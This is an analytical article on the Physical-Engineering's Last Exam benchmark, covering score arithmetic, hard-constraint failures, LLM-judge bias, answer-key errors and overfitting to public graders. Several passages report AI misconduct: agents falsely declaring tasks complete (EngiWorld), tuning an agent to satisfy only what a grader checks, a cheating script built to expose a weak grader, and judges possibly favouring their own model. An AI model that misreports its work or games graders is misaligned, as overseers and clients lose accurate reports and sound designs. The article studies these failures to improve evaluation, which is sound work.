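If the 48.3% for the private tasks and the 50.6% for the whole benchmark come from the same runs, the average on the 29 public tasks is about 55.0%. The 85 task scores add up to 85 × 50.6, or 4,301 points, and the private tasks account for 56 × 48.3, or about 2,705, which leaves 1,596 points for the public tasks. Rounding could move the average by about 0.3 points. If Google ran the private tasks again for its leaderboard, the uncertainty is larger, because an agent's score varies between runs.

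By this calculation, Opus 5.5 scores nearly seven points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. This gap could arise by chance, without Google choosing easier tasks to publish. The model's scores on individual tasks range from zero to over 90%, so its average on any 29 depends a lot on which tasks they are. If the standard deviation of the task scores is about 28 points, which is a guess based on that range, a random split into groups of 29 and 56 would often produce a gap of six or seven points in either direction.

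An agent that matches Opus 5.5 on the public tasks will therefore probably score several points lower in the private competition, even if its developer never tuned it to the published graders. The gap may differ for other models, for which Han and colleagues report only the average over all 85 tasks.

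## Why so few designs pass every safety check

On the co-authored tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code met 91% of the constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint. The rest earned no points for low cost or good performance. Han and colleagues attribute most of the configuration's lost points to missed hard constraints, since it rarely fails a task outright.

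### What the 41.3% counts

An item is a part of a deliverable that the grader scores separately, and the score for most co-authored tasks is the average over their items. If a task has four items and two meet every hard constraint, it adds two passes and two failures to the count. Han and colleagues do not say how many items the tasks have, so readers cannot convert the 41.3% into a number of tasks. The share of complete packages without a hard failure is probably lower, because a package with even one failed item does not qualify.

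The figure also covers only the 37 of 85 tasks that have the hard-constraint gate, the rule behind that lost credit. It leaves out the other 48, which are the expert-authored tasks and the four site and hall tasks. Han and colleagues give the figure for only one of the 86 configurations.

A design that fails a hard constraint may be dangerous, such as one with a cable too thin for its current, or it may just be impossible to build or run as drawn. The 91% of constraints that Opus 5.5 met includes soft ones. If it missed soft constraints more often than hard ones, it met more than 91% of the hard ones, but Han and colleagues do not report the rate for hard constraints alone.

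### How a 91% average produces so many failures

Suppose each check passes 91% of the time, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance that two checks both pass is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%, and each further check multiplies the result by 0.91. The second column of the table gives the chance that all the checks pass. The third gives the pass rate each check would need for 41.3% of items, the published result, to pass them all.

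| Number of hard constraints | All pass, at 91% each | Rate per check that gives 41.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 91.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 95.7% |
| 30 | 6% | 97.1% |

The two published numbers are easy to reconcile because each task has about 30 constraints, including both hard and soft ones. If each task had 20 hard constraints, an agent could satisfy 19 of them on average and still fail on most of its designs.

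By the same arithmetic, small improvements on each check can greatly increase the share of designs that pass them all. If an agent's pass rate on each of 20 checks rose from 95.7% to 98%, that share would rise from 41% to 67%. But to get 90% of designs through, the agent would have to pass each check 99.5% of the time.

Real engineering checks depend on each other, though. Leiphone gives the example of a cooling system, in which a pipe's diameter determines its resistance to flow, the resistance affects how the pump operates, and the resulting flow determines how much heat the system can remove. An agent trying to save on material might choose a pipe that is 10% narrower. At the same flow, pressure loss from friction is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the pipe's diameter, so it would rise by about 70%. If the agent keeps the old pump, less water flows and the system may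 no longer remove enough heat. A stronger pump costs more to buy and run, and its motor may need a thicker cable.

Such links can raise or lower the share of designs that pass every check. One wrong heat load at the start can make the pipe, the pump and the cooling tower fail together, which concentrates the failures in fewer designs and leaves more that pass everything. Trade-offs can have the opposite effect, because an agent that fixes one violation may cause another and end up with one failure in nearly every design. If ten checks each pass 91% of the time, the share of designs with no failures could be anywhere from 10% to 91%, depending on how the failures overlap.

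The share of designs that pass every check also depends on how much results differ between tasks. If half the designs passed every check and the other half passed each of 20 checks 82% of the time, the average would still be 91%, but 51% of the designs would pass everything, compared with 15% in the table. Opus 5.5's task scores vary widely, so some mixture of this kind is likely.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agent reliability over 23,392 runs, applies the same multiplication to the steps of a task and shows how unreliable the assumption of independence can be in practice. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The average over ten models was higher than predicted. It fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the formula gives about 34%.

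Keeping costs down also makes the checks harder to pass. An engineer who chooses every pipe and cable one size too large has room for small mistakes. The cheapest compliant design is usually right at several of its limits, so a slightly wrong length or load can push it over one of them. PLE scores designs on cost, which gives agents an incentive to design close to those limits.

### How good the passing designs were

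The published averages suggest that Opus 5.5's passing items received roughly half of the points available to them for design quality. Meeting 91% of the constraints gives 36.4 of the 40 constraint points. Opus 5.5 averaged 48.0 on the co-authored tasks, so quality must have contributed about 11.6 of a possible 60. If every passing item had been perfect, quality would have contributed 41.3% of 60, or 24.8 points.

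This estimate leaves out the four site and hall tasks, which have their own graders, although their scores count toward the 48.0 average. If those four scored about as well as the rest, the estimate stays near half. It would be about 68% if all four scored zero, and about 24% if all four scored 100%. The estimate also assumes that Han and colleagues averaged the constraint figures over tasks in the same way as the scores.

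A design that earns half credit can still be decent. Full credit requires matching a proven lower limit on the cost of a compliant design, which may be impossible to reach.

Opus 5.5 fell 52 points short of a perfect score. By the same estimate, it lost about 35 of those points because items failed a hard constraint, 13 because passing items could have been better, and fewer than four because of the failed checks themselves. If the failing items had passed and been as good as the others, its average would have been about 65% instead of 48%.

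### Runs that scored zero

A design that breaks one hard constraint normally still scores above zero because it keeps the points for the constraints it met. Zero scores mostly reflect more basic failures. Across the 86 configurations, 23.2% of all runs scored zero. Han and colleagues give percentages for the first two rows below and counts for the other three. The remaining numbers are calculated from those.

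| What happened | Runs | Share of zero-score runs |
|---|---|---|
| No file that the grader could score | about 1,280 | 25.3% |
| Time limit, crash, full context or output limit | about 220 | 4.3% |
| Zero on a task with constraints and an objective score | 2,020 | 39.9% |
| Zero on a rubric task | 817 | 16.1% |
| Zero at the gates of the site and hall tasks | 726 | 14.3% |

The 2,020 runs in the third row are surprising because, under the scoring formula, a total of zero means that the files met none of the constraints, not that they narrowly missed a safety limit. A nearly empty schedule or a file without the columns that the grader reads could produce this result. Han and colleagues do not say how often either happened.

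The four site and hall tasks account for a disproportionately large share of the zeros. The 86 configurations made 1,032 attempts at them, and about 70% scored zero at a gate. On the 37 tasks with constraints and an objective score, 21% of attempts delivered files that scored zero, compared with 7% on the rubric tasks. Because these gates are all-or-nothing, a model can score zero after doing most of the work correctly.

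Weak models probably account for many of the other zeros. The four open-weight models from 2025 make up 28 of the 86 configurations, and none of them averaged above 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero in only 11 of 255 runs, and six of those were on two tasks it failed every time. If all 11 had earned its average score, its result would have risen about two points.

### What might cause the hard failures

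Han and colleagues do not break down the hard-constraint failures by cause, and the published figures are consistent with several. An agent may have overlooked a rule, misread a drawing, miscalculated, or cut the cost too far.

Leiphone proposes that agents lose track of the design's current state, either by mixing document revisions or by changing one part without redoing the calculations that depend on it. The article recommends software that records which results depend on which inputs, much as programming tools track which parts of a program to rebuild after a change. If a machine's capacity changed, the software would mark its electrical circuits for recalculation, but not the unaffected structural calculations.

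As support, Leiphone notes that Opus 5.5's score on a single task varied by 15.4 points on average over three runs, but concedes that the study does not tie this to one kind of error. The gate could produce much of this variation without any confusion about revisions. A design that passes in one run and narrowly misses a limit in the next loses all its quality credit, about 28 points by the estimate above.

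Better evidence that agents leave old values in place comes from outside physical engineering. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 11 long projects in fields such as finance, auditing and law, where new information keeps arriving and each stage builds on the agent's earlier files. In one project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 wrote the correct amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculations. In an audit project, all seven systems dealt with the reviewers' comments directly, but only four passed a check that the changes had reached the other affected files.

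Liu and colleagues picked such cases as illustrations and did not count how often they occurred. Their averages suggest that stale values are only part of the problem, since the systems scored 64.1 for consistency and 58.7 for correctness. PLE also differs because its folder stays the same throughout a run, and no client sends a new number partway through. The agent has to find the current revision once and then keep its own changes consistent.

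Agents may also stop before they have checked their work properly. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on professional engineering software and found that most failed runs either ran out of turns or ended with the agent declaring the task complete when its files did not pass the checks. Running out of time is rare in PLE. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code used little more than a quarter of its allowed time on the average co-authored attempt, so it usually had time to recalculate the whole design before handing it in. The average time doesn't show whether it stopped too early or rechecked the design and missed the errors.

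Designs may also fail checks because a model replaces a missing value with a similar one. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), language models chose robot components from catalogues, and many of the motors they selected had no listed continuous power, the power a motor can sustain. A model could use peak power instead, but a motor delivers that only briefly. The study found that designs with good objective values did not necessarily meet all their linked requirements at once. This result may not fully apply to PLE, because the models in the study worked without a solver, whereas a PLE agent can write and run its own calculations.

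*Buildrix* (2026), a pilot benchmark of eight building-engineering tasks, concludes that the main barrier is how people specify the work. Agents scored close to human engineers on its tasks. PLE deliberately leaves much of the specification for the agent to find, so missing a clause in the folder could look like poor design skill. Comparing the agents' lists of applied requirements with the constraints they failed would show how often they missed a rule and how often they found it but broke it anyway.

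## How far the scores can be trusted

A PLE score could be misleading if an agent had lucky runs, the judge favoured some models, the 85 tasks happened to suit one model, or the answer keys contain mistakes. Han and colleagues tested for luck and judge bias, but published no comparable test of the task selection or the answer keys.

### Repeated runs

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6% in its three rounds of all 85 tasks. Han and colleagues found that the standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points across the model's seven harnesses. Averaging three rounds reduces the error to about one point at most, so Opus 5.5 would very probably score near 50% again if the experiment were repeated. Claude Code's rank among the harnesses is less certain, because its 49.3% round only equals the model's average in Codex.

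Scores on single tasks vary far more than the overall score. The gap between the best and worst of three runs on the same task, in the same harness, averaged 15.4 points and was 30 points or more in 105 of 595 cases. With three runs, an average gap of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging over 85 tasks reduces this to about one point (9 divided by the square root of 85), in line with the published range. An engineering firm that ran an agent once to design one building would not benefit from this averaging.

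### Another set of 85 tasks

A score depends partly on which tasks the engineers happened to write, and running the same tasks again can't show how much. Suppose a model's task scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is close to what the results for Opus 5.5 suggest. The standard error of its average over 85 tasks is 30 divided by the square root of 85, or a little over 3 points. The model could easily score 3 points higher or lower on another 85 tasks of the same kind, and a 95% margin would be about 6 points either way.

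That calculation treats the tasks as independent, but 44 of them share 12 project folders. If scores within a folder had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 3.7 points. In the extreme case where an agent got the same score on every task in a folder, it would be about 5 points.

Han and colleagues give no margin of error for the choice of tasks in PLE, although that choice is a larger source of error than the variation between runs. Mercor prints margins on the leaderboard of its APEX-Agents benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 75.5% ± 4.7 there and Claude Opus 5.5 has 73.5% ± 4.9, so readers can see that the order of those two is uncertain.

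The top two models in PLE, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are 2.3 points apart. If each model had taken its own random set of 85 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be 4.6 points, and a gap of 2.3 would mean very little. But both models did the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. The table shows how much this could help, again assuming a spread of 30 points.

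| Correlation between the models' task scores | Standard error of the gap | 2.3-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 points | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 points | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 points | 1.6 |

Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they treat it as real, so the order of the top two would be uncertain even at a correlation of 0.9. Outsiders can't do the paired comparison because Han and colleagues show task-by-task scores only for Opus 5.5. Larger gaps are much more reliable. Opus 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 9.8 points in Claude Code, which is more than four standard errors at a correlation of 0.8.

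This margin applies to claims about engineering work beyond the benchmark. Opus 5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on these 85 tasks, but that is weak evidence that it would also do so on a different 85.

### Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge

Claude Opus 5.5 judged the rubric items in the expert-authored tasks, as well as three to six written items in each of 12 co-authored tasks, where they count as soft constraints. The rubric items alone number 941, so three runs of each of 86 configurations could require up to 243,000 verdicts. At a minute per verdict, one person would need about two years of full-time work.

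Han and colleagues justify using an LLM judge by citing HealthBench and PaperBench, earlier benchmarks that used validated LLM judges to apply large expert rubrics to open-ended work. They don't explain why they chose Opus 5.5, but they did check what difference the choice made. They had Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon each regrade 1,159 runs by Opus 5.5 across all seven harnesses.

The table includes Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two judges who each passed about two thirds of the items at random would still agree more than half the time. The first row compares the second Opus 5.5 pass with the original verdicts, and the other rows compare each new judge with that second pass.

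| Judge | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Change in score on the re-graded tasks | Change over all 85 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, second pass | 98.7% | 0.97 | none | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 0.90 | +3.3 points | +2.1 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | 0.90 | +1.3 points | +0.9 points |

Opus 5.5 was the strictest of the three judges. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, its average would have been 2.1 points higher, nearly as much as its lead over GPT-6 Astra. A PLE score is therefore comparable only with scores from the same judge. Claude Code was the top harness under every judge, and the order of the harnesses changed only under Gemini 4 Argon, where Codex and Hermes switched places.

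A judge may also give higher scores to its own model's work. To test this, the researchers compared Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the 44 rubric tasks in Claude Code. When Argon replaced Opus 5.5 as judge, Argon's score rose by 3.6 points and Opus 5.5's by 1.3. The difference of 2.3 points is the combined self-preference of the two judges, which could come from either judge or both.

Because rubric tasks make up about half of the benchmark, a 2.3-point bias on them changes the overall score by about 1.2 points. That is too small to explain Opus 5.5's 7.4-point lead over Argon in Claude Code. But a bias of the same size against GPT-6 Astra would account for about half of the 2.3-point gap between Opus's and Astra's best scores, and all of the one-point gap in Codex. Han and colleagues don't report re-grading Astra's work.

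Three language models can agree on a wrong verdict, for example by all accepting a confident explanation that an engineer would reject. This risk is small when a criterion states an exact subtotal and larger when the models must judge whether a memo justifies its recommendation. The study doesn't compare the models' verdicts with those of human graders.

### Tasks that Claude Opus 5 had to fail

The co-authored tasks were repeatedly redesigned until Claude Opus 5 scored below a set threshold. Han and colleagues argue that other engineering benchmarks are close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Testing each draft on a strong model was meant to keep PLE useful for longer.

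The filter also lowers scores by removing easy tasks, whereas an engineering office has easy jobs as well as hard ones. A score of 48% on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of what share of an office's ordinary design work the model could handle.

The ranking may also be biased against Claude models. Models from one developer often have similar training, so other Claude models may be more likely than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon to fail a task that Claude Opus 5 fails. The 41 co-authored tasks count for almost half of the overall score, so a bias that lowered a model's score on them by 10 points would lower its overall score by nearly 5. If Claude Opus 5 faced a bias of that size and Argon faced none, correcting it would move Opus 5 above Argon.

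Other parts of the process could favour Claude models. Claude Opus 5 also built the co-authored tasks and wrote their first reference solutions, so where a clause has two reasonable readings, the grader may use the one that Claude models tend to choose. A Claude model also judged the rubric tasks. The selection of tasks probably worked against Anthropic's models, and nobody has measured the net effect. Anthropic's models still took first, third and fifth place, so any handicap was too small to keep them out of the top five.

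Separate scores on the two halves of the benchmark for models besides Opus 5.5 would help show whether the filter hurt Claude models in particular. If it did, Claude Opus 5 should trail GPT-6 Astra by more on the co-authored tasks than on the expert-authored ones. Outsiders could try a small version of this comparison on the public tasks.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Experts can write a difficult question and get the answer wrong. A model that answers correctly is then marked wrong, which makes the benchmark appear harder than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes in six physics benchmarks, including the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Sous, a co-author, describes the puzzle behind the project in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get about half of graduate-level physics wrong, even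 though the best models had become very strong at mathematics.

The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that need no image. The original grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics PhD students examined those 98 cases and attributed the failure to the question or its reference answer in 86, to the grader in four and to the model in eight. The researchers dropped the 86 faulty questions and retested the model on the other 116. It averaged 78.7% over four attempts, compared with 47.3% on the original 202.

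Most of that rise comes from the smaller number of questions. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 after it. The higher score is fair only if the 86 questions were faulty, which the reviewers found hard to decide. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 cases and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of the 24, one of the first two reviewers had blamed the model. The reviewers could also see an AI-generated preliminary review as they worked.

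The audit could only raise the score, because nobody checked the 104 answers that the grader had accepted. Some of those may be wrong, either because the model happened to match an incorrect answer key or because the grader was too lenient.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, gives cleaner evidence because Ansari and colleagues had specialists review every question, whether or not the model had failed it. The specialists found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% on the original set to 87.2% on the revised one. Researchers in the field had written the questions, so expert authorship alone does not guarantee a correct answer key.

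Some faults were in the grading software. In one problem from another benchmark, PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the program scored the model's answer as zero. A PLE grader could similarly reject a correct cable length if the agent's schedule gave it in feet and the grader was written to read metres.

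The physics results do not carry over directly to PLE, where agents must work through a project folder and produce files. Sous writes that models which do well on physics questions still drift and forget earlier work during a research project, so a low score on a long engineering task is plausible. Errors in the scoring would also affect PLE differently, because an incorrect hard constraint can remove all the credit for a design's cost or performance, while an incorrect rubric item affects only its own share of the score. If each task had 20 hard constraints and 1% of all hard constraints wrongly rejected good designs, about 18% of tasks would contain at least one such error. A sound design rejected by one would score at most 40%.

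Repeated runs give some evidence that wrong answer keys are not the main cause of low scores. A wrong key should reject the same correct answer every time, but Opus 5.5's score on a task often changed a lot between runs. Consistent failures are more suspicious, though they could also mean that a task is very hard. An auditor could start with the two tasks on which Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero every time, or with any check that all the leading models fail.

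Han and colleagues relied on the audit of the reference answers and on Mercor's reviews to catch such errors. Language models built the co-authored tasks, so the engineers' review is probably the strongest safeguard for those. But Han and colleagues don't report how many errors the checks found, how often reviewers disagreed, or how many tasks failed the review, so it is hard to estimate how many errors remain.

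No outside group appears to have published an audit of PLE's answer keys by early December 2026. Rogge ran six open models on the benchmark in November, but a rerun with the same graders would repeat any mistakes in them. Outside engineers could audit only the public tasks, because even the questions are private for the rest. The physics team faced a milder form of this difficulty with CritPt, a benchmark of research-level challenges whose reference solutions are not public, and had its own experts solve the challenges from scratch.

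Ghosh (2026) writes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that an evaluation is harder for others to scrutinise when its methods, code and data are private. Google could reduce this problem by letting a few outside engineers inspect its private tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

### The interests of Google and Mercor

Google sells three of the 14 models in the experiment. Its researchers also designed the scoring, chose the judge and will evaluate the entries in the private competition. Entrants who doubt their results won't be able to check the files or the grader.

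The published results show little sign that Google favoured its own models. Its best, Gemini 4 Argon, came fourth, behind two models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The researchers also chose a judge that gave Argon relatively low scores. With Argon as the judge, Argon's overall score in Claude Code would have been about 1.9 points higher and Opus 5.5's about 0.7 points higher. However, Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so Anthropic is not purely a rival.

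Mercor has a greater interest in the benchmark's difficulty than in the ranking, because a test on which the best model gets half marks is good advertising for the company's expert-made tasks. Han and colleagues call Mercor's review of the co-authored tasks independent. The review was separate from the agents that built the tasks, but Mercor was also Google's supplier on the project, and its engineers were supposed to make tasks harder as well as check them. A reviewer with no stake in the difficulty might be quicker to ask whether a task that every model fails contains a mistake.

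## Runs by outsiders and scores since the release

On 28 November 2026, Rogge described a run of PLE on six open models, including Tencent's Hy4 and Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini, neither of which was in Google's experiment. The whole run took place on Hugging Face's servers, which hosted the containers with the project folders and stored the traces, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

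Rogge's post is mostly about the practical side of running such a benchmark, which normally takes a workstation with container software, accounts with several providers and a laptop left running for a day. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 63 minutes and $17.18 per run in Claude Code. At that rate, three attempts at each of the 29 public tasks, or 87 runs, would take almost four days one after another and cost about $1,500. Doing many runs at once on rented servers can shorten the wait.

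Some things broke, and Rogge notes that the harnesses weren't built for this use. He has published his code, so others can repeat the runs or add a model without setting up their own machines.

### Comparing an outside score with Google's

An outside score is comparable with Google's only if the conditions were the same. The settings in the table could each change the result.

| Setting | Google's main experiment | What a different choice could do |
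|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 85 | Opus 5.5 averaged about 55% on the public tasks, by the earlier estimate, and 50.6% on all 85 |
| Attempts per task | Three | Single rounds for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code ranged from 49.3% to 52.0% |
| Harness | A fixed version, such as Claude Code 2.1.296 | The choice of harness moved a typical model by 3 points and one model by 12 |
| Time limit | Six hours per run | A shorter limit could cut off slow agents |
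| Reasoning | Each model's highest setting | A lower setting would probably save money and lose points |
| Rubric judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | Two other judges raised Opus 5.5's overall score by 0.9 and 2.1 points |

The time limit can make harnesses look more different than they are. Park's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the Hugging Face guide to agent evaluations, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. When the auditors moved an OpenAI model from Codex to another harness, Terminus-2, its accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when they allowed more time per task, so they attributed it to the time limit more than to ability. Google's generous six-hour limit may be one reason harnesses made much less difference in PLE.

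Outsiders have graders for only 29 tasks, which also makes their averages less precise. Assuming the same 30-point spread between task scores, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points for 29 tasks and about 6 for the full benchmark. Two models that attempt the same 29 tasks are easier to compare. If their task scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.5 points, so a lead of less than 7 points would still be uncertain.

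Google's paper doesn't give separate averages for the public tasks, so outsiders who test a new model on them have no baseline in the paper for comparison. The simplest solution is to also run one of the 14 models Google tested. GLM 5.2 would suit a test of open models because anyone can download it and it did best of the open-weight models in Google's experiment. If a new model beat GLM 5.2 by 15 points on the same tasks, with the same harness and judge, that would be good evidence of progress even if neither score matched the launch table.

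### Models newer than the launch results

Han and colleagues wrote their paper in October 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For the launch figures, Google tested the models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The launch ranking may therefore already be out of date at the top. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by up to 10.5 points in the same harness. A gain of that size over GPT-6 Astra would take GPT-6.2 Astra to nearly 59%. Fable 5 scored only 34.9%, so Fable 5.2 would have to improve on it by almost 16 points to match Opus 5.5. These figures are not forecasts, because a model can improve a lot at programming or mathematics without getting better at coordinating pipes.

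Only Google, or someone to whom it gives the private tasks, can produce a new score for the full benchmark. Relying on one source is common in AI evaluation. According to Park, the study Evaluation Cards found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from a single source. A sceptic can check scores on an open benchmark by repeating the run, but can repeat only about a third of PLE.

New scores will also have to come from the same judge as the old ones, Claude Opus 5.5. AI developers usually withdraw their models after a while, and Google will then have to choose a replacement. If it has kept the deliverables from the first experiment, the new judge can regrade them. Otherwise Google would have to start a new ranking.

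### What outsiders can learn from the public tasks

A reader can check a score on a question-and-answer benchmark using the question, the model's response, the correct answer and the grading rule. Checking a score on an agent benchmark requires more, and Park lists the task, the environment, the tools, the record of actions, the final state of the files and the grading code. If one of these is missing, an outsider may be able to see that an agent failed but not why.

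The guide, which Ghosh wrote with Ben Burtenshaw and Irene Solaiman, shows why the grading code matters. Their example is a physics laboratory that wants an agent to analyse measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The laboratory shines a laser at a sample and records the spectrum of the scattered light, which has several peaks. The ratio between two of them indicates how many defects the sample has. The agent is supposed to fit a curve to each peak and calculate the ratio from the fitted values.

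Before testing any models, the team wrote a script that cheated by skipping the fitting and reading off the height of each peak. On all eight tasks in the set, its ratio was close enough to the expected one that a grader checking only the ratio would have given it full marks. The team added a check on the fitted values of each peak, which the script could not pass.

The equivalent in PLE would be a cable schedule with a plausible total price and rows the agent had made up. Such a simple trick is unlikely to work on most co-authored tasks, which have about 30 constraints each. Google's task-building agents also looked for shortcuts in the Solver's attempts, but they could find only the ones that one model happened to try. Someone who can read the grader can design a shortcut on purpose, as the Hugging Face team did.

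An outside engineer could also test a public grader by submitting a design made by hand. If a design the engineer would sign off on fails a hard constraint, either the engineer has missed something or the grader is wrong, and the project documents should show which. The engineer could then make one cable too thin in a good design and check whether the grader detects the error. Neither test needs a language model unless the task includes items for the LLM judge.

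Traces can also show why an attempt scored zero. In the graphene example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. Eleven of those attempts produced no results file, and two contained a wrong fit. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model couldn't analyse spectra. The development set was small, with three attempts at each of eight synthetic spectra, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But missing files also caused a quarter of the zero scores in Google's experiment, so they are worth ruling out before attributing a small open model's zeros on PLE to poor engineering.

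Access to a benchmark's questions can be enough for a useful audit, even when the answers are secret, as they were for CritPt. Ansari and colleagues audited CritPt and kept 54 of its challenges. After their experts' corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of these in at least one of four attempts. Outsiders can't audit PLE's private tasks in this way.

### Training on the test and tuning to the grader

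Because the tasks and graders are public, developers can raise a PLE score without improving a model's engineering ability, either by training the model on the 29 tasks, perhaps by accident, or by tuning an agent to the graders.

Han and colleagues print the correct subtotal for the surety-bond memo when they explain how the rubrics work, so at least one answer is public even without the task files. If that task is in the private set, they have revealed the answer to an item with a weight of 10. A model that had memorized the subtotal would still have to produce the table of corrections, but it could work backwards from it to look for the missing items.

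Tuning the harness is harder to judge, because some of it is legitimate. A developer might see in the public results that agents often fail to recheck clearances after moving a pipe, and add a step that requires it, which should help on any building. Another developer might notice that a grader checks only certain columns of a schedule, and have the agent neglect everything else. Both changes would raise the public score, but the second would make the design worse for a client.

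The private tasks are a way to tell the two apart. Humanity's Last Exam has public questions too, but Scale Labs describes a private set that its makers use from time to time to measure overfitting, where a model does better on the published questions than its real ability warrants. PLE relies much more on its private tasks, because they make up 56 of the 85 and decide the competition.

A model could score higher on the public tasks than on the private ones simply because the public tasks are easier, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove overfitting. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have a gap of nearly seven points, which is more useful to compare with other models' gaps than to judge alone. If the task scores of two models have a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between their gaps is about 4.3 points. Strong evidence of overfitting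 would then require a gap of 15 or 16 points, about 9 more than Opus 5.5's. With so few tasks, a developer could gain several points by tuning to the public graders without anyone being able to show it.

Competitors who can enter often could overfit to the private set too. Suppose someone submits ten equally good versions of an agent, and Google runs each three times on the 56 tasks. Given how much Opus 5.5's results varied between runs, the best of the ten would score about one point above their true average by luck. That is small, but it equals the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Limiting the number of entries would reduce the problem, but Han and colleagues don't mention a limit.

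The private tasks aren't completely secret either. To test a model that runs on another company's servers, a harness has to send it the contents of the project folder. The LLM judge, also a commercial model, has to receive the rubric criteria. Providers often promise not to train on their customers' data, so the risk depends mainly on whether they keep that promise. Google DeepMind has piloted a technical solution, double-blind evaluation, which Park mentions. The test runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, where the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see the model's weights.

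### What to open and what to keep private

Private tests have become common in AI evaluation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, said in October 2026 that 60% of the latest version of its Intelligence Index came from evaluations with private questions or withheld answers. In their guide, Ghosh and coauthors accept that hiding tasks reduces contamination, but point out that it doesn't guarantee quality. They suggest protecting the questions while publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the tasks' design.

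PLE comes fairly close to this. Han and colleagues explain the scoring formula, list the harness versions and describe how engineers and agents built the tasks, and the 29 public graders show how the method works in practice. But a sound method can still produce a faulty task. Outsiders can read that every constraint comes from a source document, but they can't check that the limits in the private tasks were copied correctly.

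Google could release more without giving away the answers, such as a table of every model's score on each private task, with each task identified only by an anonymous label and its discipline. The table would let others calculate margins of error and find the tasks that no model can do. Google could then send those tasks to outside engineers first.

It could also publish some private tasks each year and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then inspect the published tasks, although they would find any errors only after those tasks had counted towards the ranking. At the average fees Google paid for the first 85 tasks, ten replacements would cost about $40,000 in engineers' time. Scores from before and after each change might not be directly comparable, because the new tasks might be easier or harder than the old ones. Running a few older models on both sets would show the difference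 in difficulty.

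## Other engineering benchmarks and human engineers

Physical-Engineering's Last Exam argues that leading agents have already saturated most older engineering tests and that those tests are far from real design work. There is little evidence of saturation, but the second claim is better supported.

### How close the older tests are to saturation

Han and colleagues support the saturation claim with results from two benchmarks. Leading models score above 80% on one level of EngiBench, a set of 1,760 textbook-style problems, and the best agent beats the baseline on 97.9% of the tasks in Frontier-Eng. They give no such results for EngDesign, DrafterBench or ElecBench, the other engineering benchmarks in their comparison.

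The 97.9% figure for Frontier-Eng is less impressive than it sounds, because it appears to count any improvement on a task's starting solution, however small. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 tasks in which an agent starts with a working but often naive solution and tries to improve it. In one, the agent has to charge a lithium-ion battery as fast as possible without breaking limits on voltage, temperature and wear. After each attempt, a simulator reports whether the solution is feasible and how good it is. The 97.9% is equivalent to 46 of the 47 tasks. When the researchers gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b 500 attempts per task, it improved on the starting solution in all 47.

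The benchmark's main measure can't show saturation either, because it is a model's average rank among the nine models tested, and nine ranks always average five, however good the designs are. GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.63. GPT-5.4 had averaged 5.68 before the researchers reran it, and they report no rerun of the other models, so the order at the top is uncertain. Han and colleagues count only three of the 47 tasks as physical engineering in PLE's sense. GPT-5.4 came last on all three of the benchmark's structural tasks, which are to lighten a truss, lighten a tower and stiffen a beam.

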